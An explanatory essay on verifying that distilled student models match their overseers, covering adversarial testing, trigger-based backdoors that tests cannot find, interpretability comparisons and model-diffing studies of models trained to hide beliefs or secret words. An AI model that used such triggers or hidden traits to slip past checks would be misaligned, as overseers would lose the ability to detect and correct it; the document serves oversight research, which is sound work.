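Testers can deliberately search for failures. In a 2022 experiment at Redwood Research, Ziegler and colleagues paid people to look for them. A language model added one sentence to three-sentence story excerpts, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury. The classifier was the student, and its overseer was the group of contractors whose judgements it had learned from.

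The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the results of each. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce thousands more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added almost 19,000 training examples.

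Before this training, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure by hand and 13 minutes with the tool. Afterwards, they took 44 and 26 minutes. The training roughly doubled the time needed to break the classifier, but contractors could still break it.

An ordinary test showed no improvement. On 100,033 fresh passages, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries, or about one per 50,000 passages. The low rate depended on a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages. A story generator can try another sentence when one is blocked, but a student that has to act every time can't use such a strict threshold.

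Search times also depend on who is searching. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the later classifiers. The researchers, using the same tool but different tricks, found more blatant failures. So if a long search finds no failures, the student may be robust, or the searchers may not have thought of the right trick.

Christiano, who proposed the experiment, has used a simple model to explain why searching harder may not be enough. If the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, a year of searching turns up about 24 failures, and extending the search to a thousand years adds only ten more. The student works in a world far more complex than any test, and that world will eventually produce failures the testers never reached.

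### Inputs that testers can't construct

Some failures can't be found by searching for inputs that trigger them. For example, a student might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger describes a large family of such cases, in which recognising a trigger is much easier than producing one. Digital signatures also fit this pattern, since anyone with the public key can check a signature but only the holder of the private key can make one. A student that misbehaved only when given a valid signature would pass every test written by someone without the private key.

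The Redwood tool wouldn't help here. It works because replacing a word usually moves the classifier's score a little, so a contractor can approach a failure step by step. A signature that is almost right fails the check just as a random string does, so the tester can't tell when they are close. Hubinger also describes triggers for which nobody knows whether a matching input exists, whereas the factors of RSA-2048 are known to exist.

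This argument shows that a clean test record can't rule out such a student, however clever the testers are, but not that ordinary training would produce one. One response is to let testers describe a dangerous input without constructing it. Another is to prove mathematically that no input leads to unacceptable behaviour. Such a proof needs an exact definition of unacceptable behaviour, which the overseer's judgement doesn't provide. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition and proving that the fast student never departs badly from it. A commenter doubted that this was practical, expecting it to take vastly more queries than training does. Christiano replied that the overhead might be small if the property was easy to satisfy and the task itself used most of the student's capacity.

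### Looking for traces on ordinary inputs

A checker who can't construct the trigger for a harmful act may still be able to find the machinery that produces the act. This relies on Christiano's argument that a skilful harmful act uses machinery that also runs on the training data. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a network's weights according to their effect on the loss for the training inputs. A part of the network that does nothing on those inputs gets no useful adjustment, so it can't become skilled.

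Christiano illustrates this with aliens who breed people to solve mathematical problems and judge them only by their answers. After a few generations, everyone faithfully solves every problem they are given. If the aliens could look inside people's heads, they might discover that people solve the problems only because they believe they will die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. The aliens could not learn this from the answers, although the motive is present during every test.

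The argument is weaker for the trigger than for the harmful act. Planning a theft takes skill, which the student must have developed on training data, but comparing an input with a stored phrase takes hardly any. A checker might find the planning mechanism, which an honest student also needs, and miss the small mechanism that would direct it towards theft. The argument also helps little with benign failures, because a student can make mistakes where it has learned nothing.

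A commenter on Christiano's post thought the argument assumed that AI systems would not generalise well beyond their training data, and wasn't confident that this would hold for a system with general intelligence. Christiano replied that he didn't intend this assumption. He said a skill may work perfectly well in new situations, but it must have done something on the training data, because a model becomes intelligent only by being optimised to perform well there. The commenter accepted this, and had thought Christiano meant that a model couldn't act intelligently on unfamiliar inputs.

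The same commenter also objected that inspection can add safety but probably can't guarantee it, since nobody can be sure that the tools reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. Christiano's own advice gives this objection some support. If developers keep training away the failures their tools reveal, they may be left with only those the tools can't reveal. He therefore recommends that a team with any doubts about its methods treat even one potential catastrophe found by inspection as a near miss, and seriously rework the project before continuing.

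## Comparing the student's mechanism with the overseer's

When the overseer is a neural network and the developer has both models' weights, a checker can record what teacher and student compute on the same input, change those computations and observe the effects. This lets the checker find out whether the student reaches its decisions through the same intermediate results as the teacher. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that nobody can measure or manipulate the weather, an economy or a brain as precisely as a neural network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that behavioural safety measures aren't robust to failures such as a model that only pretends to be aligned, but leave open whether current inspection methods are good enough to catch them.

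### Similarity scores

The simplest comparison runs both models on the same inputs and measures how similar their activations are. Comparing activations one by one usually fails, because the student may have fewer of them and two networks can store the same information along different axes. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares which inputs each model represents similarly. If the overseer's activations are similar for bids 3 and 8 but different for bid 5, a student with similar representations should show the same pattern.

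Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, give the calculation. Let X hold the student's activations on m inputs, one row per input, and let Y hold the teacher's. After subtracting each column's average, compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which contain the similarity of every pair of inputs within each model. Then

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

where tr(KL) multiplies the matching entries of K and L and adds up the results. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling either model's activations doesn't affect it.

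CKA can be high even when the student and teacher differ in an important way. Suppose a teacher represents which bid is cheaper as +3 or −3 on one axis, and the certificate as +1 or −1 on another. The student represents price in the same way, but uses the second axis for the firm's familiarity instead of the certificate. Even on bids where these three facts are unrelated and each value is equally common, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. Price dominates the score because it varies most, although the certificate can decide who wins.

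Two models may also hold the same information but rely on it to different degrees. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the language model BERT with its distilled copy, DistilBERT. One late component had very similar activations in both models (cosine similarity 0.93), but disabling it cut the teacher's performance on a number-sequence task by 77% and the student's by only 5%.

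The similarity score also depends on which layers are compared. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the twelve-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. CKA averaged 0.75 when they paired layers with the same number and 0.92 when they paired layers at the same relative depth. Yet the student had lost a well-studied GPT-2 ability. After a text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and the student 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The similarity scores don't contradict this result, because they came from short stories rather than sentences like this one, but a checker who relied only on the 0.92 score would have missed the failure.

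### Interchange interventions

A better test changes the student's activations and compares the effect with a prediction. For the bids, it works as follows.

1. The checker writes the overseer's procedure as a set of variables with rules connecting them. Here the variables are which bid is cheaper, whether that bid has a certificate, and the decision, which follows from the other two.
2. The checker proposes where the student stores each variable. For example, "certified" might be a direction in the activations of layer 12.
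3. The checker picks a base case in which the cheaper bid has a certificate, and a source case in which it doesn't.
4. The student processes the source case, and the checker records the activations at the proposed location.
5. The student processes the base case, but the checker overwrites that location with the recorded activations and lets the later layers continue from there.
6. The checker makes the same change in the written procedure, keeping the base case's prices but setting "certified" to no. The procedure now picks the dearer bid, and the checker sees whether the student does the same.

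The checker repeats this for many pairs and calculates

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs where student and procedure agree after the swap / all pairs

Student A, which checks certificates, switches to the more expensive bid, while Student B, which relies on familiarity, stays with the cheaper one. B may well have detected the missing certificate, but its choice doesn't depend on whether the certificate is there.

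Familiarity and certification went together in 99% of B's training cases, so B may store something that reflects both. If the swap also carries over the source firm's unfamiliarity, B's choice will change because of that rather than the missing certificate. Using a source case with a familiar but uncertified firm avoids this. Testing on random pairs can also make B appear to follow the procedure when it doesn't. If 90% of cheaper bids have a certificate, B agrees with the procedure on about 82% of random pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), because the base and source usually have the same certification status. But B's accuracy is zero on pairs with familiar firms where the swap should reverse the decision.

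Student C, which predicts the reviewer's verdict, passes the certificate test along with A. The verdict depends on the certificate, so the swap changes C's choice too. To tell A and C apart, the checker would have to swap something else, such as whether C expects a review, but the overseer's procedure gives the checker no reason to look for it.

Geiger and colleagues provide the theory behind these tests, which they call causal abstraction. A written procedure abstracts a network if changing a variable in the procedure has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. The procedure is much simpler than the network, and they break the simplification into three operations. For A, the checker ignores activations that have no role in the procedure, groups many others into the single variable "certified", and treats many slightly different activation patterns as the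 same value, "yes". The theory also covers features that share neurons. For these features, the checker re-describes the activations along new axes, swaps the value on one axis and converts the result back.

An ordinary behavioural test is the simplest case, a procedure with an input, an output and no intermediate steps. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an accuracy of 100% means the procedure abstracts the network exactly, while a lower accuracy means it is an approximation. In practice, the checker only knows the accuracy on the pairs tried. A checker who searches thousands of locations will also find some that fit by chance, and should confirm the chosen location on new pairs.

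This approach handles compression well because the checker can test the teacher and student for the same procedure at different locations in each. If both pass, they both compute the intermediate results specified in the procedure, even if the teacher takes forty layers and the student takes ten.

### Causal scrubbing

Swapping the certificate can't show that nothing else influences the student. Suppose A also favours firms from the mayor's district. The certificate still has its predicted effect on most bids, so the favouritism could easily escape notice. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a related test that Geiger and colleagues bring under the same theory. The checker states which activations matter and what they represent, then replaces all of them with activations from inputs that should be equivalent:

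- The activations for "certified" come from another case with the same certificate status.
- The activations for the price comparison come from another case with the same result.
- Everything else comes from cases picked at random.

Scrubbing leaves the student's decisions unchanged if the hypothesis is complete, but changes some of them if A favours the mayor's district. Suppose 5% of cases involve a firm from the district, and the favouritism reverses the decision in all of them. Scrubbing moves the reversals to a random 5% of cases, which changes about 9.5% of all decisions (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). The total number of reversals stays about the same, so the checker has to compare individual decisions rather than averages.

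Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both take replacement activations from inputs the checker already has. If a student misbehaves only on inputs that contain a particular digital signature, and the checker has no such inputs, neither method is likely to trigger the misbehaviour.

### What students keep, merge and drop

Haskins and Adams regard causal scrubbing as hard to scale, because someone has to design each hypothesis by hand. They compared three teachers with their students, but traced full circuits only in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. In BERT and DistilBERT, they examined a few key components. Full circuits would have been too complex to extract from Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron, a student half its size, so they measured how much each model depended on its individual components. Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a multilayer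 perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

The most detailed comparison used the GPT-2 pair and a simple task. The model reads a text that follows the pattern "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2" and has to supply the next number. Its score is log(p(correct)/p(incorrect)), where the incorrect answer is the last number already given. Haskins and Adams disabled components one at a time, by replacing their activations with averages from scrambled sequences, and kept those whose loss cut the score by at least 20% as the circuit. The circuit alone retained about 80% of the score in each model, and both models preferred the wrong number when it was removed.

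The researchers matched the heads by working out each one's role from the tokens it attended to. For the MLPs, they compared the three directions in which the activations varied most. They then checked the roles with probes and by patching activations from intact sequences into scrambled ones.

The student kept the heads that detect the numbers, move them to the end of the text and work out the next one. It appeared to merge two late MLPs into one, although its similarities to them were only moderate (0.63 and 0.69). It had no counterpart to a teacher head that researchers had previously described as detecting repeated items. The probes suggested that this head mainly records the previous number, so labels based on attention patterns can be misleading. The student also lacked an MLP that pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number. Disabling that MLP slightly improved the teacher's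 score, so its absence probably helped the student.

Disabling one of the shared heads did much more damage to the student:

| Role of the disabled head | Change in teacher's score | Change in student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moving them to the final token | −42% | −73% |
| Computing the next number | −35% | −78% |

Disabling one component cut the score by 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in its student, averaged over all components. The averages were 6.3% and 16.9% for the BERT pair, and 0.8% and 2.2% for the Llama pair, even though the Llama student scored slightly higher than its teacher on this task. Some of the increase is unavoidable because each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so even a perfectly proportional copy would rely about twice as much on each component. The students' averages were between 2.6 and 4 times their teachers'.

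Haskins and Adams interpret this as a sign that students may perform less well on unfamiliar inputs. That is possible, but they disabled components and didn't test new kinds of input. A student with no backup for its number-detecting head may still work perfectly on every sequence it is given, because nothing disables the head in ordinary use.

They also propose an alignment score that a program can calculate without anyone working out each component's role. It matches every teacher component t to the most similar student component s and computes

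A = average of similarity(t, s) × (1 − |I(t) − I(s)|)

where I, the influence, is how much disabling a component hurts its model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The GPT-2 pair scored 0.95 on the number task. But it also scored 0.92 on the task with Mary and John, which the student fails.

The averaging probably explains much of this. GPT-2 has 156 components, and most have little influence on any one task. If ten essential components had no counterpart and the other 146 matched perfectly, the score would still be 0.94. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which aren't teacher and student, scored 0.77 on the number task. A checker should therefore compare the student's score with an unrelated model's, as with agreement rates.

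### Inherited mechanisms

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found a mechanism that appeared to survive distillation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should continue with a number above 32. GPT-2 did so 94% of the time and DistilGPT-2 87%. In GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9 does much of the comparing. In DistilGPT-2, head 1 of layer 4 attended to almost the same tokens, with an average correlation of 0.945. Haskins and Adams had matched the same two heads in their number task.

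Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively remapping the mechanism to an earlier layer, and suggest that a circuit survives if it fits within the student's depth. They call this a candidate explanation because they studied only one pair of models and two circuits. They also didn't trace the student's whole year-comparison circuit.

A simpler explanation may be that the student inherited these heads, since DistilGPT-2's developers initialised it with copies of every other layer of GPT-2. All three heads in the table have the same number within their layer in teacher and student (4, 11 and 1), which would be a remarkable coincidence if the student had rebuilt them from the teacher's outputs. If the student did inherit them, these results are little evidence of what a student with a different design and different starting weights would learn from its teacher's outputs.

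### Training the student on its teacher's circuits

Wadhwa and colleagues tried to transfer a mechanism deliberately. Their method, circuit distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

The sum runs over matched pairs of attention heads, and λ sets how much the match counts. To pair the heads, the researchers disabled each one and measured how far accuracy fell below the student's starting level. They then matched each student head to the teacher head with the closest result. This method is rough because a head that reads prices could be paired with one that reads certificates if disabling either lowers accuracy by ten points.

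The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 billion and 3 billion. The two tasks were tracking which object was in which box and reasoning about people's beliefs. In the belief task, if Sarah leaves her book in a drawer and Tom moves it while she is away, the model should answer that Sarah still believes it is in the drawer. Earlier work had described circuits for both tasks, and the researchers trained only the 11–15% of the student's attention heads that belonged to those circuits.

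The table gives the accuracy of the larger student. "Circuit only" means that the researchers disabled every attention head outside the circuit.

| Training | Boxes | Boxes, circuit only | Beliefs | Beliefs, circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 70% | 58% | 56% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Teacher's probabilities, all weights | 78% | 71% | 63% | 58% |
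| Teacher's answers, circuit heads | 77% | 75% | 62% | 57% |
| The same, with whole layers aligned | 79% | 78% | 63% | 60% |
| The same, with matched heads aligned | 82% | 79% | 65% | 65% |
| The same, with random heads aligned | 63% | 61% | 49% | 41% |
| Teacher, for comparison | 85% | 81% | 76% | 76% |

Aligning matched heads gave the best result on both tasks, but on the beliefs task the full model gained only two or three points over the other methods. Aligning random heads left the student worse than before training. This suggests that the pairing, though crude, was good enough to matter.

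Better answers don't show that the mechanism transferred, so Wadhwa and colleagues ran further tests on the smaller student with the box task. Training on answers alone raised its accuracy from 68% to 73% but brought it hardly any closer to the teacher's mechanism, with CKA between matched heads rising only from 0.37 to 0.41. Circuit distillation raised CKA to 0.71, which is unsurprising because its loss rewards higher CKA.

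Two measurements that the loss didn't directly reward are more convincing. In the heads that should look up the contents of a box, attention to the correct object was 0.37 before training, 0.44 after training on answers and 0.56 after circuit distillation. The correlation between the student's and teacher's rankings of heads by causal importance was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers and 0.55 after circuit distillation. Circuit distillation therefore made the student more like the teacher, but the match was still far from exact.

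Circuit distillation requires a teacher whose internals are accessible, a circuit already identified in that teacher, and a student that can already do the task a little. CKA is also no longer an independent check once it is part of the loss, so a developer who trains on one comparison should keep a different one for testing.

### Distilled reasoning models

The circuits above each handle one short task. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) studied three students (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They used crosscoders (feature dictionaries learned jointly from two models) to compare each student with the model it had been before distillation.

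Baek and Tegmark found that most features appeared in both the students and the original models. Those specific to the students included features for self-correction, often around the word "wait", and for checking an answer. Removing features that were often active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively" made the students much less likely to produce these words but changed the original models very little. A smaller effect on the original models was to be expected, because the researchers removed only features that were stronger in the students.

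Strengthening a single feature could make a student check its answer to "What is 5-1?" over and over. Strengthening another made it reason more briefly and with fewer doubts. These features clearly influence how long the student thinks, but it's unknown whether they work as R1's own do, because the study didn't examine R1's internals. The study identified what distillation had added to the student, and a faithfulness check would also have to compare those additions with the teacher.

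Later work shows how easily a student can pick up the appearance of reasoning. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, cite a finding that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few cue words, even when those words are inserted into text that contains no reasoning. They also created teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions, and trained small students on each teacher. The teachers stopped writing out their reasoning at a certain proportion, and the students' weights changed most around the same point.

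The researchers then identified a small set of directions common to the weight changes in students of the "thinking" teachers. Removing them cut words such as "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of their former frequency, but in many cases removing random directions of similar strength did nearly as much. Adding the directions at double strength to a short-answer student produced the words early in its answers, but the student rarely finished a solution. In 41 of 54 combinations of student and teacher blend, the trained student solved fewer problems than the same model without training. A checker who found the "wait" features in both teacher and student would have learned more about their style than about their reasoning.

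### What a mismatch shows

If a careful comparison finds that teacher and student work differently, the difference may be harmless compression of the kind Christiano and colleagues expected. DistilGPT-2, for example, dropped a component that made its teacher worse at continuing number sequences. Students also differ from one another, so some mismatch with the teacher is normal. Kim and colleagues allowed for this by using the difference between students of the same teacher, trained on separate halves of the data, as a baseline for the difference between students of different teachers. A checker needs a similar baseline before treating a mismatch as a warning.

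A student may have learned a shortcut that works only on familiar inputs. Haskins and Adams cite earlier research which found that standard distillation often leads students to rely on accidental correlations. Student B does this, and an interchange intervention would reveal the shortcut before any new firms entered the market.

A checker can often decide between the two views by working out what each mechanism would do, finding an input on which the results would differ, and running the student on it. For B, such an input is a bid from a familiar firm without a certificate. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that the student that gives John the drink he was handing over may favour whichever name appears more often. A text that mentions Mary three times and John twice would help settle this, because a student that counts names should then answer correctly.

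If two mechanisms give the same answer on every possible input, as two correct methods of sorting a list do, the difference between them can't cause a failure. For large models, checkers will rarely understand both mechanisms well enough to establish this. They may also be unable to construct an input on which the two mechanisms give different answers, as with the digital signature. An unexplained mismatch in a component that matters to the decision is therefore a reason to limit what the student may do, even if it has passed every test.

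### When the overseer is a person

The checker cannot swap activations in a human overseer's brain, so they can only test a hypothesis about the overseer's procedure, and must do so in two stages.

In the first stage, the checker tests whether the hypothesis describes the person. The purchasing officer may report taking the cheaper bid unless it lacks a certificate. The checker can show the officer pairs of bids that differ only in the certificate, then pairs that differ only in the firm's name, and see which difference affects the decision. In the second stage, the checker uses interchange interventions to test whether the student follows the same procedure. If the written procedure matches the officer in 95% of cases and the student in 98%, the officer and student agree in at least 93%.

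This limit covers only decisions, and only on cases like those tested. The officer's reasoning could still differ from the written procedure. For example, the officer might check the letterhead instead of the certificate, and so far every firm with a proper letterhead has had a certificate. The student would then pass every swap against the procedure but disagree with the officer about a certified firm that changed its letterhead.

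Amplification makes the overseer somewhat easier to examine. A person who consults a model leaves a record of their questions and the model's answers. In the railway example, the record would contain a separate cost for each tunnel. The checker can look for a tunnel's cost in the student's activations, swap it between two plans, and see whether the recommendation changes as it should under the person's arithmetic. But a student that fails this test may have found a sound way to compare plans without pricing each tunnel. The record also doesn't show why the person asked those questions or how they weighed the answers.

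## Finding what distillation changed inside the student

A checker who can't look inside the overseer can still compare the student before and after distillation, because most students start as a pretrained language model and the developer usually keeps a copy. This is a form of model diffing, which means finding what differs inside two related models. For each difference, the checker asks whether it follows from what the overseer meant to teach. If a purchasing officer has taught a student to check safety certificates, the checker would expect stronger features for certificates and prices, but not a new feature for firms from the mayor's district.

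Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018 and compare it to code review, where programmers read only the lines that have changed. That works because somebody has already approved the other lines. A diff won't reveal faults that the student had before distillation, or lessons it failed to learn. The railway student that leaves out tunnel maintenance might show no suspicious change, because its fault is a change that distillation failed to make.

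### Differences in average activations

The simplest diff subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this on web text unrelated to what the model had been learning. For each token position j, they computed

δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ after training − hⱼ before training)

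where h is the list of activations at the middle layer. They used 10,000 samples and only the first five tokens of each. Averaging leaves the part of the change that stays the same whatever the text is about.

The result, δ, is a list of numbers that nobody can read directly, so the researchers translated it into words in several ways. Patchscope inserts δ into the model while it processes a short, repetitive prompt, and records which tokens the model predicts. Steering adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the training added. One model had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cat coffee.

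The researchers tested 33 planted-behaviour models, which developers had trained to have a known hidden trait. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave dangerous advice, six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover. The researchers gave the translated differences to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. A second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. Roughly, a 2 means that GPT-5 found the general topic, and a 4 means that it also found specific details.

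| What GPT-5 had to work with | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Activation differences helped much more than extra questions did. Even with them, GPT-5 usually found the topic but not the details. This matters when the overseer meant to teach the topic but the student learned something false about it.

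### Why the traces are so easy to read

If every training document is about baking cakes, a student can lower its loss by representing "cake baking" all the time, whatever it is reading. Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. To test the idea, they ran both models on the same text and replaced only the part of the trained model's activations that lies along δ:

h′ = P h(before) + (I − P) h(after), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

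P picks out the component along δ, and I − P keeps everything else. If the constant signal is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting other text. Removing it made all three of the tested models worse on the training documents. On other text, the Qwen and Llama models improved. The Gemma model got slightly worse, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions did similar damage, so its result is little evidence either way on overfitting.

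If this explanation is right, varied training data should also weaken the signal. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding one web sample for every ten documents reduced the traces substantially, and with equal amounts GPT-5 no longer scored above 2 on average. Some of this drop may reflect weaker learning, since measured belief in the false facts also fell, especially in the Llama model. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

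This is a serious limitation for checking distilled students. A developer who combines ten specialist teachers in one student trains it on varied data, and an unwanted trait may come from a small part of that data. The 91% success rate applies to models that are easier to interpret than such a student. Minder and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and recommend that people who build models with planted behaviours mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour.

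One result is more encouraging. They repeated the comparison using the model from before chat training, so the difference included all of chat training as well as the false facts. GPT-5 still did about as well as before on the ten models they tried. A narrow final stage of training can therefore be detectable alongside a broad earlier one, which would help if a developer ends with a small, specialised round of distillation.

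### Differences in output scores

A language model computes its token probabilities from raw scores called logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores before and after training:

Δ(v, x) = logit of token v after text x, in the trained model − the same logit in the original model

1. Both models read about 1,000 ordinary texts, and the checker records their logits at the first 30 positions of each.
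2. At each of these 30,000 positions, the checker lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. The checker counts how often each token appears on the lists, and reads the most frequent ones.

This can reveal changes far too small to notice in the student's writing. Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. Its logit rises by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) relative to tokens that haven't changed, which may be enough to put it on the list. A tester who only read the student's output would have to read about 100,000 tokens to see it once.

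The researchers compared Diff Mining with activation differences on cake-baking models built from Qwen3 1.7B, whose training data ranged from false-fact documents alone to a mix with twice as much web text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led GPT-5 to better answers at every ratio. This partly answers the worry about diluted training, but the comparison covered only one small model and one set of false facts. It also used the logit lens for the activation method, reading δ through the model's output layer, although Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope gave stronger results.

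A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer and had then been trained to conceal them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One belief was that graders favour recipes containing chocolate, and "chocolate" appeared on 12.5% of the lists. The tokens it found also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches a belief about probabilities.

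The researchers had the list of 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs. Someone without the list who saw "chocolate" would know to ask the model about chocolate, and might well discover the belief. "Math" and "Tech" also count as matches, but would help them much less.

Kocher and colleagues also examined a real distilled student, a Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". A checker could easily explain these, since the student was supposed to learn to reason at length. But Kim and colleagues found that students can pick up such words without the reasoning that normally goes with them, so the list confirms a change in style but doesn't show how well the student reasons.

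When a student has learned several things, a single list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore put the score increases in a large table M, with one row per position and one column per token, and approximated it as

M ≈ WH

where no entry in W or H is negative. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python code, one group contained baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Nobody had meant to teach the headings, but they are harmless.

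Mixing in web text also had an unplanned effect, often raising the scores of pornographic words. The researchers suggest that the web text may contain such language, or that earlier training had suppressed these words and further training on broad data brought them back. If the second explanation is right, distillation on broad data could undo some of a student's safety training, and a diff might show this before a behavioural test did.

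### How a crosscoder separates old features from new ones

An average difference blends everything that training changed. A crosscoder breaks the activations of both models down into a shared list of features, so that a checker can examine the changes one at a time. It is a small network trained on pairs of activations, a(before) and a(after), recorded while the two models read the same text. In the version by Lindsey and colleagues, it first computes how active each feature is:

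f = ReLU(E(before) a(before) + E(after) a(after) + b)

E(before) and E(after) are tables of weights, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder then tries to rebuild each model's activations from the same f. Every feature i has two directions for this purpose, dᵢ(before) and dᵢ(after), and the rebuilt activations â are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity, plus a constant. Training minimises

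loss = ‖a(before) − â(before)‖² + ‖a(after) − â(after)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(before)‖ + ‖dᵢ(after)‖)

The first two terms measure the crosscoder's error in reconstructing each model's activations. The third penalises every active feature in proportion to the length of its two directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the crosscoder could use thousands of features at once, and few of them would correspond to anything recognisable.

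To classify a feature, the checker compares the lengths of its two directions:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(after)‖ / (‖dᵢ(before)‖ + ‖dᵢ(after)‖)

A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature. A value near 1 means only the trained model has it, and a value near 0 means training removed it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The features fell into three clear groups: between four and five thousand belonged to each model alone, and the rest were shared. Most shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models. For a few thousand, the two directions were unrelated or even opposed, and the researchers suspect that the trained model was using an old concept in a new way. A checker who looked only at R would miss these features, because R depends on length and not on direction.

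R can also make two features look equivalent when only one of them affects behaviour. The self-correction features that Baek and Tegmark found in distilled reasoning models seemed to have counterparts in the original model. But strengthening these counterparts didn't make the original model correct itself more often, and the researchers concluded that the counterparts probably just detect the word "wait".

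### New features that aren't new

The crosscoder's penalty on active features can make an old feature look as if distillation created it. For one feature on one input, let s be the feature's true strength in one of the models and u the strength with which the crosscoder rebuilds it. The crosscoder minimises (s − u)² + λu, which gives u = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Suppose λ is 2 and distillation has strengthened the feature from 0.9 to 3. The crosscoder then rebuilds it with a strength of 2 in the student and zero in the original model. R is therefore 1, and the feature looks completely new, although the original model already had it at 30% of its strength in the student.

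The same penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a shared feature in two. If a shared feature has activity f and directions of length 1 in both models, its penalty is 2λf. Two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty, λf + λf. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage the crosscoder from listing one concept as both lost and newly learned.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), cited by the *Delta-Crosscoder* paper described below, addresses both problems, which researchers call shrinkage and latent decoupling. It trained two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, one with the usual penalty and one with a rule called BatchTopK. Instead of penalizing length, BatchTopK keeps only the most active features in each batch of inputs, about K per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the reason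 to shrink weak features, and splitting a feature now takes two places instead of one.

Even with BatchTopK, crosscoders tend to learn shared features and miss rare new ones. A feature that helps rebuild both models usually lowers the loss more than one that helps with only one, and changes that appear on few inputs barely affect the loss. The features that do belong to one model are also hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on a large share of inputs and respond to several unrelated things.

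### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed the training so that small differences count for more. They set aside 20% of the features as shared and left the other 80% to represent differences between the models. They then added a term to the loss:

L(Δ) = ‖(a(after) − a(before)) − (D(after) − D(before)) z‖²

D(before) and D(after) contain the feature directions for each model, and z is the activity of the features that aren't set aside as shared. The crosscoder has to predict the difference between the two models directly, without help from the shared features. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and recorded how each model processed its own answers and the other's. The answers differ because of the training, so they reveal changes that ordinary text might not.

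They tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours and up to 9 billion parameters. Six gave dangerous advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, two treated false facts as true, one concealed the word "gold", and one expressed a love of cats. For each model, they examined the three features with the highest R. They counted a success if strengthening or weakening a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected and the texts that activated it most were related to the training.

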